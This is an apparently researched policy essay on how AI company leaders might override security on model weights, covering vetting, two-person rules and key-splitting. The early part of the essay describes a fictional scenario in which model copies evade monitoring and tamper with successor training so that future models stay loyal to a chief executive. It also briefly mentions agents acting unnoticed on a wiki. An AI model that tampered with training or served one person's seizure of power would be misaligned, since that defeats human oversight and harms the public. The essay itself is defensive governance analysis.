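Forethought describes how a company could unintentionally make it easier for someone to seize power. In its example, a company builds an AI system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management argues successfully that these would harm productivity. The system will therefore carry out unethical instructions as long as they're legal, including some that could later help someone seize power. Management only wanted productivity, but its hasty decision removes a protection against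 a future leader with worse motives.

When Forethought published this argument in April 2025, it said the danger depended on AI far more capable than any that then existed. That gap has since narrowed. In June 2026, Anthropic said it was on a path towards systems able to improve themselves, and OpenAI said it aimed to build an automated AI researcher. Neither company has claimed to have the obedient workforce Forethought described.

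Forethought also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the proposed safeguards on the way to taking power. It gives three reasons to adopt them anyway. A leader can't remove some safeguards, such as government oversight, alone. Others are harder to abolish once they run efficiently and people understand the reasons for them. And a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never think of trying. The last reason is speculative, but it applies to smaller abuses too, since an executive is less likely to misuse an unlogged model if nobody is allowed to have one.

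### The scenario of a chief executive's takeover

Kastner (2025) turned these ideas into a fictional scenario, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In it, the CEO of a leading AI company fears that the government will soon push him aside. He has private access to a model that never refuses requests and keeps no record of conversations, and he asks it to help make the company's future models loyal to him.

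The main obstacle is the company's automated monitoring. He already has many administrator permissions, and he gets the rest from a few submissive employees by claiming he needs them for a secret investigation into spies. Copies of the model then tamper with the training of the next generation. The government later sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access, but the company's models already serve him and pass on their loyalty to their successors. He ends up as the real power behind an American president.

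Much of this is far-fetched by today's standards, but the central security failure is ordinary. The chief executive gives a false reason for needing an exception, and subordinates who don't want to argue grant it. Kastner notes that a more mature company would have given him only the access his job required, and would have needed several people to approve anything more. In the story, fear of slowing down had kept such measures from becoming a priority.

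Members of the AI Futures team put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%. The range is conditional on humanity avoiding a takeover by AI systems themselves, so the overall probability is lower. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 30% would multiply by 0.7 and get 1.4% to 14%. The estimate covers every way one chief executive might succeed, and the team would raise it to include small groups. These are guesses by one team that drew heavily on Forethought's work, so they aren't independent support for Forethought's argument. In a cross-posted version, Kastner called the story one of a few that seemed to him about equally likely.

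The story needs four assumptions:

- Developers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend.
- Checking what goals a system has remains difficult, or companies fail to do it, so nobody notices the tampering.
- One company in one country has a commanding lead.
- The chief executive wants power enough to take it when the chance comes.

The first two assumptions are in tension, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. If nobody can tell what goals a system has, it's hard to see how its developers could be sure they had given it the right ones. The chief executive couldn't tell a loyal AI from one that was using him until it no longer needed him, so he would have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead. Many safety researchers at the leading companies also doubt the first assumption. There is some evidence for the second, since companies failed for weeks to notice what hundreds of their own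 agents were doing.

The third assumption doesn't fit today's industry, in which OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals. A competitor with a similar model could help a government investigate or resist, though the government-forced merger later in the story would remove that protection. Secrecy is another weak point. OpenAI employees talked to reporters about the wiki incident even though, by their account, executives had pressed them not to. A conspiracy that needs even a few employees can leak, but leaks become less likely as AI systems take over more of the work.

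According to the paper itself, a suitably concerned government could prevent such a takeover more easily than it could prevent AI systems from developing the wrong goals. The paper also predicts that if the technical problems are hard enough to force a government-led slowdown, officials will watch the companies closely, which would make a takeover even less likely.

These doubts greatly weaken the case for the upper end of the range, but they weaken the case for the security advice much less. Even at a company with close rivals and imperfect AI, a chief executive could obtain an unlogged model or collect permissions on a pretext. The executive might then spy on colleagues or gain an advantage in a boardroom dispute, or a hacker might find the unguarded account. Limiting executives' access is worthwhile for those reasons even if the chance of a coup is close to zero.

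There is no public evidence that any AI company leader has attempted anything like this, but OpenAI's founders did worry about it. In an email that came out in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned against a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". His objection applied whatever the intentions of the person in charge, which is an argument for relying on governance rules rather than character.

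### How often it happens

Nobody outside the companies can count how often leaders override security, because what the public knows comes mainly from people who resigned or spoke anonymously. Reporting laws do little to change this. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover incidents like the one on the German wiki. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI on the wiki incident but would not say when.

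Outside investigations have also had narrow limits. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, to examine what had happened. OpenAI set the terms, which limited the review to roughly the week of the breach and a few days at the company's offices, and excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. An inquiry that looks back no further than the week of an accident is also unlikely to examine the decision that made it possible, which an executive may have made months earlier.

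Executive decisions are harder for outsiders to detect than misbehaving AI agents. The wiki's moderators could see strange edits piling up on their pages. A postponed review or an executive's exemption from a device rule harms no one outside the company until a thief exploits it, and even then the theft may never be traced to that decision.

Some causes of overrides are also more likely to become public than others. A leader in a hurry gives orders openly to many people, some of whom resent the orders and may later talk to a reporter. A leader who is working for a foreign state or acting under a threat has a strong reason to involve as few people as possible. Haste is probably the most common cause, since companies are regularly under time pressure, but it dominates the public record partly because hasty overrides leak more easily.

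## What vetting of executives and directors can and cannot detect

The US government already vets the leaders of companies that do secret work for it before deciding whether to give them a security clearance, which is permission to see classified information. AI companies own their model weights, which are not normally classified, so nobody needs a clearance just to control them. But the clearance system is the most developed procedure for judging whether to trust a leader, and its record with senior people gives some idea of what vetting could do at an AI company.

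### How the government examines a person

An employer starts the security clearance process by applying on the employee's behalf, as SpaceX did in 2018 when it sought a top secret clearance for its chief executive, Elon Musk. The applicant fills in a detailed questionnaire. Investigators then examine the person's finances and relationships, interview friends and family, and collect documents on their past, according to Deccan Herald's *Elon Musk and SpaceX face federal reviews*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from December 2024. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, handles these investigations for contractors.

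Officials compare the findings with the SEAD-4 adjudicative guidelines. According to Just Security's 2026 article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the factors they weigh include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. Most of these are warning signs, not offences. A large debt makes a bribe harder to refuse, but it doesn't prove that somebody takes bribes. A close relative in a hostile country may give that country's government a way to apply pressure.

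Vetting continues after a person receives a security clearance. Under the federal regulation *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions* (eCFR), continuous evaluation uses automated record searches to help officials reassess that person at any time, supplementing periodic reinvestigations.

People with security clearances must also report on themselves. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) applies this duty to contractors' cleared staff as well as to officials. Musk, for example, had to report foreign travel, meetings with foreign leaders and any use of drugs, including prescribed ones.

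Colleagues are the remaining source of information. The regulations define "adverse information" to include anything that reflects badly on a cleared employee's integrity or suggests that they may no longer protect secrets properly. The company must run an insider threat programme that gathers such information and passes it to the government.

Automated searches don't require anyone's cooperation, but they find only what is in a database. The government learns of an executive's private conversation with a foreign minister only if the executive or a colleague reports it, or an intelligence agency intercepts it.

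### Which leaders need a clearance

The rules for companies are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires the senior management official, who is accountable for running the facility and is often the chief executive, to hold a clearance as high as the company's. The same requirement applies to the facility security officer, who supervises the protection of classified material, and the official who runs the insider threat programme. All three must be US citizens, except in exceptional circumstances.

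The company must also list anyone with a majority stake or with "direct or indirect authority" over its management. Together with the security officials, these people are the key management personnel. The definition covers a controlling shareholder who holds no office.

The agency that supervises the company's secret work, such as the Defense Department, can require each of these other people to get a clearance, or it can let the company exclude them. To exclude a director, the board passes a resolution stating that the director doesn't need classified information, won't have it, and holds no position that would let them harm the company's handling of classified contracts. *§ 95.18 Key personnel* sets a similar rule for companies regulated by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

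Exclusion protects documents reasonably well but would protect model weights much less, because the resolution covers only classified contracts. An excluded director of an AI company could still vote to appoint a new chief executive, cut the security budget or lower the standard of protection for the weights.

The eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* also allows new appointees to be excluded temporarily. A new senior management official can start work before officials finish vetting them, provided the board excludes them from classified information and a cleared employee takes over their security duties. The temporary resolution omits the claim that the person can't affect how the company performs its classified work, which is sensible because a chief executive can.

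An AI company that wants its leaders vetted under this system cannot apply for eligibility itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, on the grounds that it needs classified information for a government requirement. Even then, the vetting may miss the most powerful person. A company can put its classified work in a subsidiary, and the supervising agency decides separately whether the parent company also needs to be eligible. If the agency decides that it doesn't, the parent's chief executive might never be investigated.

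### What exists for AI companies

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. It gave them 120 days, which ran out in early October. The possible forms of help it lists include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence on threats and improving the security of data centres. The memorandum does not specify whose vetting the government would assist, or mention executives or directors. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, by the law firm Crowell, describes the effort as voluntary.

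Just Security's article describes how such help might work. It mainly covers foreign employees, whose position became precarious on 12 June, a week after the memorandum, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it suspended the models everywhere until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. The article recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct instead of their nationality.

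Government help could also get around a legal obstacle. If a California employer has an outside firm investigate an employee, state law requires the employer to describe the inquiry, get written consent and offer the employee a copy of the report. A company that suspects someone of working for a foreign service would be unlikely to want to share its findings with them. The government could keep the sensitive findings to itself and tell the company only whether it recommends giving the person access. This would work for an engineer, but a recommendation about the chief executive would have to go to the board, because everyone else at the company works for the chief executive.

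The article also proposes matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person's access could do. Most staff would need only basic checks, while the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would get the closest scrutiny. A chief executive without server credentials might therefore get only basic checks. The key management rules avoid this mistake because they are based on authority as well as access, and any vetting scheme for AI companies should do the same.

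*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, November 2026) summarises a Financial Times article reporting that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. Anthropic says it vets staff strictly. In its share sale documents, it warned that people apply for its jobs under false identities and that foreign states could pressure staff after they join.

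Nearly all of this concerns employees. One exception is Meta, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses the company's most advanced AI work. A founder may never have gone through a hiring check. An internal-risk team that investigated its own chief executive would need the board's protection.

### The case for vetting leaders

Vetting is meant to keep leaders who are disloyal or open to pressure out of the job, or to remove them from it. It works only if such leaders leave traces, investigators find those traces, and the government or the board acts on the findings.

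The claim about traces is most convincing for recruitment by a foreign state. Recruiters usually offer something, such as money, a business deal or a job for a relative, and the recruit has to receive it somehow. Coercion leaves fewer traces. Investigators can find the debts and secrets that a blackmailer would use, and a person who has already told them about an affair has one less secret to protect. But kidnapping and deception leave no trace in advance. An interest in power is easy to find in chief executives and rarely means they are planning to misuse it.

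Investigators find it harder to spot suspicious foreign ties in leaders than in junior staff. An unexplained account abroad stands out when a young engineer has one, but a chief executive may have foreign investors, customers on several continents and regular meetings with ministers, all for good business reasons. When officials considered Musk for a top secret clearance, they worried about his business interests in China, where his company Tesla has a factory. They approved him after more than two years, over twice the average time.

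A rule that excluded everyone with foreign ties would also lose many good leaders for each bad one it stopped, because very few people in any large group are spies. Just Security cites figures from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology showing that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

### Peter Williams at Trenchant

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant develops exploits, programs that use software flaws to break into devices, for the US government and selected allies. In October 2025, he pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. He had taken eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer.

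In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The crime left many traces. He signed several written contracts with the broker, some of which included regular payments for continued support. He took payment in cryptocurrency and spent it on watches, jewellery, holidays and property. The government put the price of the software at up to $4 million and his employer's loss at $35 million.

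The thefts began in 2022, and a check before Williams took the job would have found almost none of this. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, writes that he had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 until the mid-2010s. That agency had presumably vetted him, and his background was close to ideal for a company like Trenchant.

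Continuous checks had a better chance because property purchases create records. But a general manager can afford an expensive watch, and cryptocurrency is harder to follow than a bank transfer. The case shows that a senior manager who is selling secrets can leave the kind of evidence vetting looks for and still continue for three years. It doesn't prove that the clearance system failed, since neither the prosecutors' statement nor Uren's article reveals what clearance Williams held or how investigators identified him.

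Williams's position also put him in charge of the investigation when Trenchant suspected a leak. Williams dismissed a researcher, who later told the news site TechCrunch that he was "a scapegoat" and had never had access to the tools he supposedly leaked. Closer vetting might have caught Williams sooner, but it couldn't stop him from directing the investigation at someone else while the company still trusted him. To prevent that, a company needs a rule that the head of a unit can't investigate a leak from it.

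Uren expects governments to respond by encouraging stronger personnel security at such firms. That is reasonable, since Williams acted out of greed, the motive that vetting is best suited to detect. The case is weaker evidence about overrides because, from what is public, Williams stole things he could already access, and nobody has reported that he changed a rule or ordered a subordinate to break one.

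### Leaders whom vetting would pass

Investigators find nothing wrong with a leader who is in a hurry. Friends describe a hard worker, the bank accounts are in order, and there are no unexplained contacts abroad. The ambition or optimism that may later lead to a rushed order is common among executives, so it does not stand out.

Vetting may be able to detect haste, because someone who ignores security rules has often done so before, and former colleagues will remember it. Investigators could usefully interview the security staff at a candidate's previous companies, who would know more about this than family and friends. But evidence of rule-breaking doesn't always lead to exclusion. While Musk's application for a security clearance was pending, he smoked marijuana, which the clearance rules prohibit, on a popular podcast, and he received the clearance anyway. Drug use and carelessness about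 security are different things, but a board choosing a chief executive would probably be at least as forgiving of a brilliant candidate who had once rushed a launch.

Another objection is that people change. An executive may pass every check, then go through a costly divorce, become convinced that the company must win whatever the consequences, or receive a tempting offer from a foreign government. Continuous vetting partly addresses this by detecting new debts and criminal charges, probably sooner than a reinvestigation years later would, but it can't detect a change of mind.

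Vetting also leaves the leader's authority unchanged. The US rules give a cleared senior management official additional security duties. This person appoints the facility security officer and the head of the insider threat programme. Once a year, they certify to the government that the company has inspected itself, corrected any faults and fully supported the security programme. The person most able to weaken security therefore chooses the people who watch for insiders and vouches for the programme to the government. Staff may also be less willing to question an order if they know that the government has cleared the person who gave it.

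The rules do not rely on vetting alone. The government inspects companies, sometimes without notice. A company that wants to depart from a requirement must explain why in writing, propose substitute measures, say how long the exception would last, and wait for the supervising agency's approval. Even a chief executive with a perfect record must wait for that approval, and these governance rules would also restrain a leader whom nobody had vetted. However, they protect only classified information, and an AI company's leaders can usually waive their own rules on model weights without asking the government.

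### SpaceX's reports on Elon Musk

The remaining objection is that the people who must report on a leader work for that leader. The best-known test of this objection is at SpaceX, which received at least $10 billion in Pentagon and NASA contracts between 2019 and 2023. Elon Musk runs both SpaceX and xAI, so the question also concerns him directly.

The Air Force pays SpaceX to employ staff who make sure that cleared employees, including Musk, meet their reporting duties. According to the New York Times investigation, since at least 2021 Musk and his team had not reported some details of his travel and his meetings with foreign leaders. When staff asked whether to report things that Musk had posted on social media or that newspapers had covered, senior managers sometimes told them not to, often without giving a reason. For years the staff complied because they feared losing their jobs.

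In November 2024, Cody Miller, an Army veteran who worked on clearances at the company, emailed senior executives and accused them of choosing which government rules to follow. Human resources called him the same day and pushed him to leave, and he agreed to resign. The company also dismissed or forced out other employees who had complained.

The government did find out, however, because some SpaceX staff went to the Defense Department's inspector general and other agencies. The inspector general opened a review in 2024. The Air Force and the Pentagon office for intelligence and security began their own that November, after questions from Senator Jeanne Shaheen and another lawmaker. Under the regulations, agencies run hotlines that contractors' employees can use "without fear of reprisal", and companies must tell their staff about them. That promise did little for the SpaceX employees who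 lost their jobs.

Most of the evidence comes from unnamed people, though the reporters also saw internal documents and Miller's email. No agency had accused Musk of revealing classified material, and it was unclear whether he had told SpaceX to leave things out. He described the report as the work of "deep state traitors". The case tests whether a company will report fully on its own chief executive, and by this account SpaceX did not. It provides little evidence about Musk's loyalty.

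Musk's case also tests whether a company can keep its chief executive out of sensitive discussions. Around August 2023, the Air Force refused Musk access to its most closely held programmes. One Pentagon official attributed this to his foreign contacts and investments and to a lack of explanation for some of the contacts. The Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, said that such a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that a person is a security risk. SpaceX told the Defense Department that it kept Musk out of the most sensitive discussions, but officials remained concerned that he had joined some of them. Excluding a chief executive from meetings at his own company depends on employees being willing to refuse him.

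The three reviews have apparently produced no public finding. In April 2025, House Oversight Democrats (2025) listed them under the heading "Compromising of DOD Investigations of Musk's Companies". The accusation came from political opponents, but Musk was by then a senior adviser to the president, and two defence officials had told reporters that Pentagon leaders discouraged discussion of the matter for fear that he would target them.

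Outsiders have had difficulty learning even which clearances Musk has. Clearance status is traditionally private between the individual and the government (Government Executive, 2025). In October 2025, a judge ordered the government to release some details after the New York Times sued. The government had argued that Musk's public statements did not reveal whether his clearance came with conditions or waivers (Department of Justice, *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Def. Counterintelligence Sec. Agency*, 2025). In March 2026, the court let the government withhold two categories of clearance (Department of Justice, *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Defense Counterintelligence Security Agency*, 2026). If AI leaders held clearances on the same terms, their employees and the public would have to trust that the vetting had been thorough.

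### Deterrence and the power to revoke

Vetting may prevent harm without detecting any. An executive who expects regular checks may turn down a suspicious offer or report an attempt at blackmail early. No one can count these refusals, so judging vetting only by the people it has caught underrates it. But vetting deters only leaders who expect to be found out and have something to lose. Williams evidently expected to get away with it. A leader who is rushing doesn't think of the decision as misconduct, so the prospect of an investigation is less likely to change it.

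The power to revoke a clearance gives the government more leverage. A company must have a cleared senior management official to remain eligible for classified work, so if the government revokes that official's clearance, the company must replace them or lose its eligibility. The government can also invalidate the company's eligibility, which stops it winning new classified contracts, or revoke that eligibility, after which the company must return or dispose of its classified material.

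The government does revoke prominent people's clearances. In August 2026, the Pentagon revoked Kendall's own, alleging that the former Air Force secretary had disclosed classified details about the president's aircraft to the media, according to CBS News' *Pentagon revokes security clearance of former Air Force chief*. Kendall had left office and, unlike Musk, had no rocket company on which the Pentagon depended. Musk's standing has recovered since he fell out with the president in 2025. The Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group critical of both men, reports in *Trump and Musk* (2026) that the defence secretary named Musk co-leader of a panel advising on future wars in September 2026. Presidents can also grant a clearance over their officials' objections.

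The two cases differ in too many ways to prove that the government spares people it needs. Still, officials are bound to hesitate before disqualifying the head of a company that launches their satellites, and they would also hesitate if they used the company's AI in military planning. The June 2026 memorandum may incidentally reduce this hesitation because it directs agencies to buy advanced models from several suppliers. A government with three good suppliers can more easily disqualify the leader of one.

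For now, the threat of revoking a security clearance gives the government little influence over how AI leaders treat model weights. A chief executive without a clearance has none to lose, and one who has a clearance risks losing it mainly by mishandling classified information. The government could change this by making weight security a condition of its contracts, so that a leader who waived a security control to meet a launch date would endanger the company's government business. That might deter haste, which background checks do little to address. Because the deterrent would be the contract penalty, it would work just as well on a leader nobody had investigated.

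### An invented example

How many harmful overrides vetting stops depends on why leaders override security. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose that, without vetting, leaders would order 100 harmful overrides across many companies and years, and that vetting stops 40% of those caused by recruitment, 20% of those caused by coercion, 10% of those caused by power-seeking, and none of those caused by deception or haste. Multiplying the number of overrides from each cause by the percentage stopped, and adding the results, gives the total that vetting stops.

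| Cause | Share that vetting stops | Overrides in a mostly hasty world | Stopped | Overrides in a world of active spies | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 40% | 10 | 4 | 60 | 24 |
| Coercion | 20% | 15 | 3 | 20 | 4 |
| Deception | 0% | 15 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Haste | 0% | 50 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Power-seeking | 10% | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 8 | 100 | 28 |

The vetting is equally good in both worlds, but it stops 28 overrides in the world of active spies and only 8 in the mostly hasty one. Investigators who caught every recruited leader would raise those totals to 64 and 14. The gain is small in the mostly hasty world because 65 of its 100 overrides come from haste and deception.

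If interviews with former security staff kept out a tenth of the leaders who would rush, rather than none, vetting would stop another 5 overrides in the scenario where haste causes most overrides. That is more than it stops in that scenario by catching spies. So a company that believes haste is its main problem should spend less effort checking foreign bank accounts and more finding out how a candidate has treated security staff.

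Counting overrides also treats them as equally harmful. Suppose that an override by a recruited leader does ten times as much damage as any other, because it delivers the weights to a hostile state. In the scenario where most overrides are hasty, vetting stops only 8% of overrides but would prevent about 23% of the damage. In the scenario with active spies, it would prevent about 38% of the damage. This is the best argument for vetting leaders even if few are recruited. The argument is weaker if a hasty decision lets the same state steal the same weights.

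Nobody knows which mix of haste, spying and blackmail is closer to the truth, because haste becomes public more easily than the other two. The mix may also change, because as the weights become more valuable, a foreign state will pay more to recruit somebody who can order their release.

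## Two-person rules for leadership decisions

A two-person rule requires a second person to approve an action before it goes ahead. The rule applies equally whether the leader requesting the action is a spy, a kidnapping victim or an honest person in a hurry, so it can stop overrides that vetting would miss. Its value depends on whether the second person can recognise a harmful order and feels free to refuse it.

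### From nuclear weapons to computer systems

The American armed forces adopted the two-person rule during the Cold War so that nobody could misuse a nuclear weapon alone. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground missile control centre, two officers have to turn their launch keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

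The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the rule dual authorisation in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. A system with this control carries out certain commands only after two authorised people approve them. NIST describes it as a way to reduce insider risk, and suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

NIST's text on dual authorisation leaves a blank for the organisation to list the commands that need two approvers. A company could require two people to delete a backup but only one to copy the model weights, and still truthfully say that it uses dual authorisation.

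Other NIST controls apply the two-person rule to particular risks. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, available as an online copy, requires two people to approve and carry out changes to selected parts of a system, and both must have the skill to judge whether the change is correct. *Dual Authorization*, an entry copied by the security company Tenable, applies the same rule to moving or deleting audit records. Without that protection, a leader who got past one control could have the evidence removed.

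A stricter NIST standard, SP 800-172, protects sensitive but unclassified government information. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*, it requires dual authorisation for critical "organizational operations" as well as system operations. This wider scope suits leaders better because chief executives seldom type commands themselves. An executive who signs a contract giving a partner access to the weights has made the important decision before any engineer carries it out.

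### Approval on paper and approval in hardware

A company can require two executives to sign a form before anyone copies the weights. If an engineer is technically able to start the copying without the form, the policy works only as long as the engineer insists on seeing the signed form. Many engineers who would insist on this with a colleague would give way to the chief executive.

Software can enforce the same policy by refusing to start the copying until two people approve it from separate accounts. But an administrator may be able to switch off the check, add an approver who will go along with them, or reach the files by another route. At SL3, RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code, and calls it critical that nobody can bypass this. The loopholes it wants closed include direct access to the files and a "force submit" feature, which pushes a change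 through without review.

Hardware controls are harder to get around. The company encrypts the stored weights and keeps the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without revealing it. The device itself checks the approvals. For example, it may require two people to insert smart cards, so a chief executive's order to decrypt the weights has no effect unless two cardholders carry it out. At SL4, RAND's researchers no longer rely on software alone at the most critical points.

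Hardware protection has limits, however. Servers need a model's weights in usable form while it answers customers' questions, so someone who can copy the servers' memory may not need the key. At SL3, RAND recommends letting staff use the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult. People must still decide whether a new data centre is a good idea, so a company needs written approvals for contracts, partners and new sites, as well as technical enforcement against copying the weights.

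### What AI companies say they require

Anthropic described its two-party control in a 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections. Any employee who needs access to the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that runs its security systems, and expects outside partners that host its models to have their own approval controls.

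Taken literally, "any employee" includes the chief executive, but the description doesn't mention executives or specify whether someone may approve their own manager's request. It also covers access to the weights but not the decision behind that access, so an engineer acting on the chief executive's order could give that order as the reason.

Anthropic presents the control partly as protection against stolen accounts. For that purpose, an approver only has to check whether a colleague really made the request. Restraining a leader is harder, because the approver has to refuse a genuine request.

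The report also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work still to do. So in May 2025 at least some of Anthropic's controls could be bypassed, though the company did not say which ones or by whom. When it announced the protections, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Its current policy names the chief executive only in the recommendation, described earlier, for much more capable AI.

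Less information is available about other companies. Carlucci and colleagues included multi-party access controls in their model of a typical frontier company, but caution that some of the model's controls are assumptions and that not every developer has all of them.

RAND's recommendation is more demanding than the control Anthropic describes. At SL3, several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy of the weights. They approve a fixed number of copies in advance, the company records them, and no more than 20 people can make copies. The executive's approval adds little protection if that executive works for the person who wants the copy.

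### What independence adds

The protection from a two-person rule depends heavily on the choice of approver. As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 100 leaders would order a harmful transfer of model weights, and that an independent approver who examines such an order wrongly agrees 1% of the time. The transfer succeeds only if both happen, a chance of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

If the approver is a subordinate who agrees 60% of the time because they could be fired for refusing, the rate of harmful transfers is 0.01 × 0.6, or 6 in 1,000, compared with 10 in 1,000 without any approver. The subordinate stops 40% of harmful transfers, while the independent approver stops 99%, but an auditor with a checklist would find a two-person rule at both companies.

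Variations on the example, for 10,000 leaders of whom 100 would give the harmful order:

| Arrangement | Chance that a harmful order gets approval | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| No second approver | 100% | 100 |
| One subordinate | 60% | 60 |
| Two subordinates who decide separately | 36% | 36 |
| Ten independent people, any one of whom may approve | 9.6% | about 10 |
| One independent approver whom the leader did not choose | 1% | 1 |

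Adding a second subordinate helps only if the two decide independently. If the second signs because the first already has, the figure stays at 60. Even independent approvers provide much less protection if the leader can ask one after another until someone agrees. If each of ten approvers has a 1% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. To prevent this, the company can have someone other than the leader assign the approver and treat a refusal as final unless the board reverses it.

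An approver is independent in this sense if the leader can't choose, dismiss or reward them, but an independent approver may still lack competence. A retired judge who understands nothing about data centres might approve any request with the right paperwork, and so be no better a check than the subordinate. The nuclear rule addresses this by requiring both people to understand the task. For model weights, the approver needs either technical knowledge or an adviser who doesn't work for the leader.

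AI systems may soon complicate two-person rules. Anthropic uses its Claude models to help review routine code changes, mainly to less sensitive files. This is a reasonable way to save time, but a model is a poor substitute for an independent approver of a leader's orders if that leader controls the model's training.

### Sharing a key among several people

A plain two-person rule fails if one of the two people is ill or refuses to come to work. A threshold scheme allows for absences by giving keys to more people than are needed to act. In a "3 of 5" scheme, any three of the five key holders can act together.

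In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret number into shares. In a scheme that needs two people, the secret is the height at which a straight line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the secret, but a single point fits lines that cross the axis at any height, so one holder alone learns nothing about it. A scheme that needs three people uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and larger schemes use more complicated curves.

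Once enough holders combine their shares, however, the whole secret exists on one computer, and whoever controls that computer could keep it. A hardware security module avoids this by keeping the key inside the device and counting approvals instead of combining shares. It should also show the holders what they are approving, since the same key that opens the weights for a backup could open them for a thief.

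The number of keyholders and the number of keys required also determine who can act without whom. If five people hold keys, two of them outside the company, and any three can act, the three insiders can copy the weights without the outsiders. If the company requires four keys, the insiders need at least one outsider, but two absences then prevent any action because only three keys remain.

Insiders can't act alone if the scheme requires more keys than there are insiders. The scheme can tolerate a number of absences equal to the total number of keys minus the number required. With three insiders, the company must require at least four keys, and to tolerate two absences as well it needs six keyholders. Three of the six are outsiders, who can't act alone either because they hold only three keys.

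Another solution keeps five holders and requires three keys, at least one of them from an outsider. Of the ten pairs of holders who could be absent, only the two outsiders would block everything, whereas any pair would under the plain four-key rule. The more flexible rule needs hardware or software that can tell insiders from outsiders, and the company has to protect those settings too.

These calculations depend on who counts as an outsider. A lawyer whose firm earns most of its income from the company is an insider for this purpose. If one of the two outside holders is such a lawyer, four of the five holders depend on the company, and the four-key rule also fails.

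### The Alameda exemption at FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who also owned Alameda Research, a trading firm that used the exchange. FTX's software automatically closed a customer's trades when losses grew too large for the money in the account. A colleague wrote an exemption for Alameda into the code on Bankman-Fried's instruction. Alameda could then keep trading when any other customer would have had to stop, and it lost money that belonged to FTX's customers. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

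The exemption protected an owner's firm from a financial control rather than a security control, but it had the same form as an unrecorded exception to a security rule. Other customers had no reason to suspect it.

The exemption for Bankman-Fried's own firm took two people, one with the authority to order the change and one with the ability to write it. A second person is no safeguard if they just follow orders. A formal code review might not have helped either if the reviewer also worked for Bankman-Fried. A reviewer from outside the company would have been more likely to object, since the purpose of such an exemption is hard to miss.

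### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took cryptocurrency worth about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. Transfers from the wallet they emptied required approval from several people, and several people signed this one, but the transaction was not what it appeared to be.

As far as is known, none of the approvers was obeying a superior against their better judgement. They all failed because they relied on the same false picture of the transaction. If each of three approvers wrongly agrees 1% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three do so once in a million cases. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has tampered with what all three see, the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 1,000. Adding a fourth approver who looks at the same screen would hardly reduce that risk.

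Approvers should get their facts from different sources. For a model transfer, one could check the destination with the security team, another could read the contract, and each could use a separate device to confirm which file the company is about to send. This takes longer than simply approving the request, but it would also help when someone has deceived the leader.

### The US president's sole authority

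The American two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires crews to work in pairs but does not apply to the president, who alone can order the weapons' use. The president would normally consult advisers but doesn't need their agreement. Officers check that the order came from the president but don't judge whether it is wise, although they may refuse an illegal order.

The usual argument for letting the president alone order a nuclear launch is speed, because incoming missiles could leave only minutes to decide. Critics answer that this argument doesn't apply when the United States would use nuclear weapons first, and some want to require the agreement of Congress or a second official in that case.

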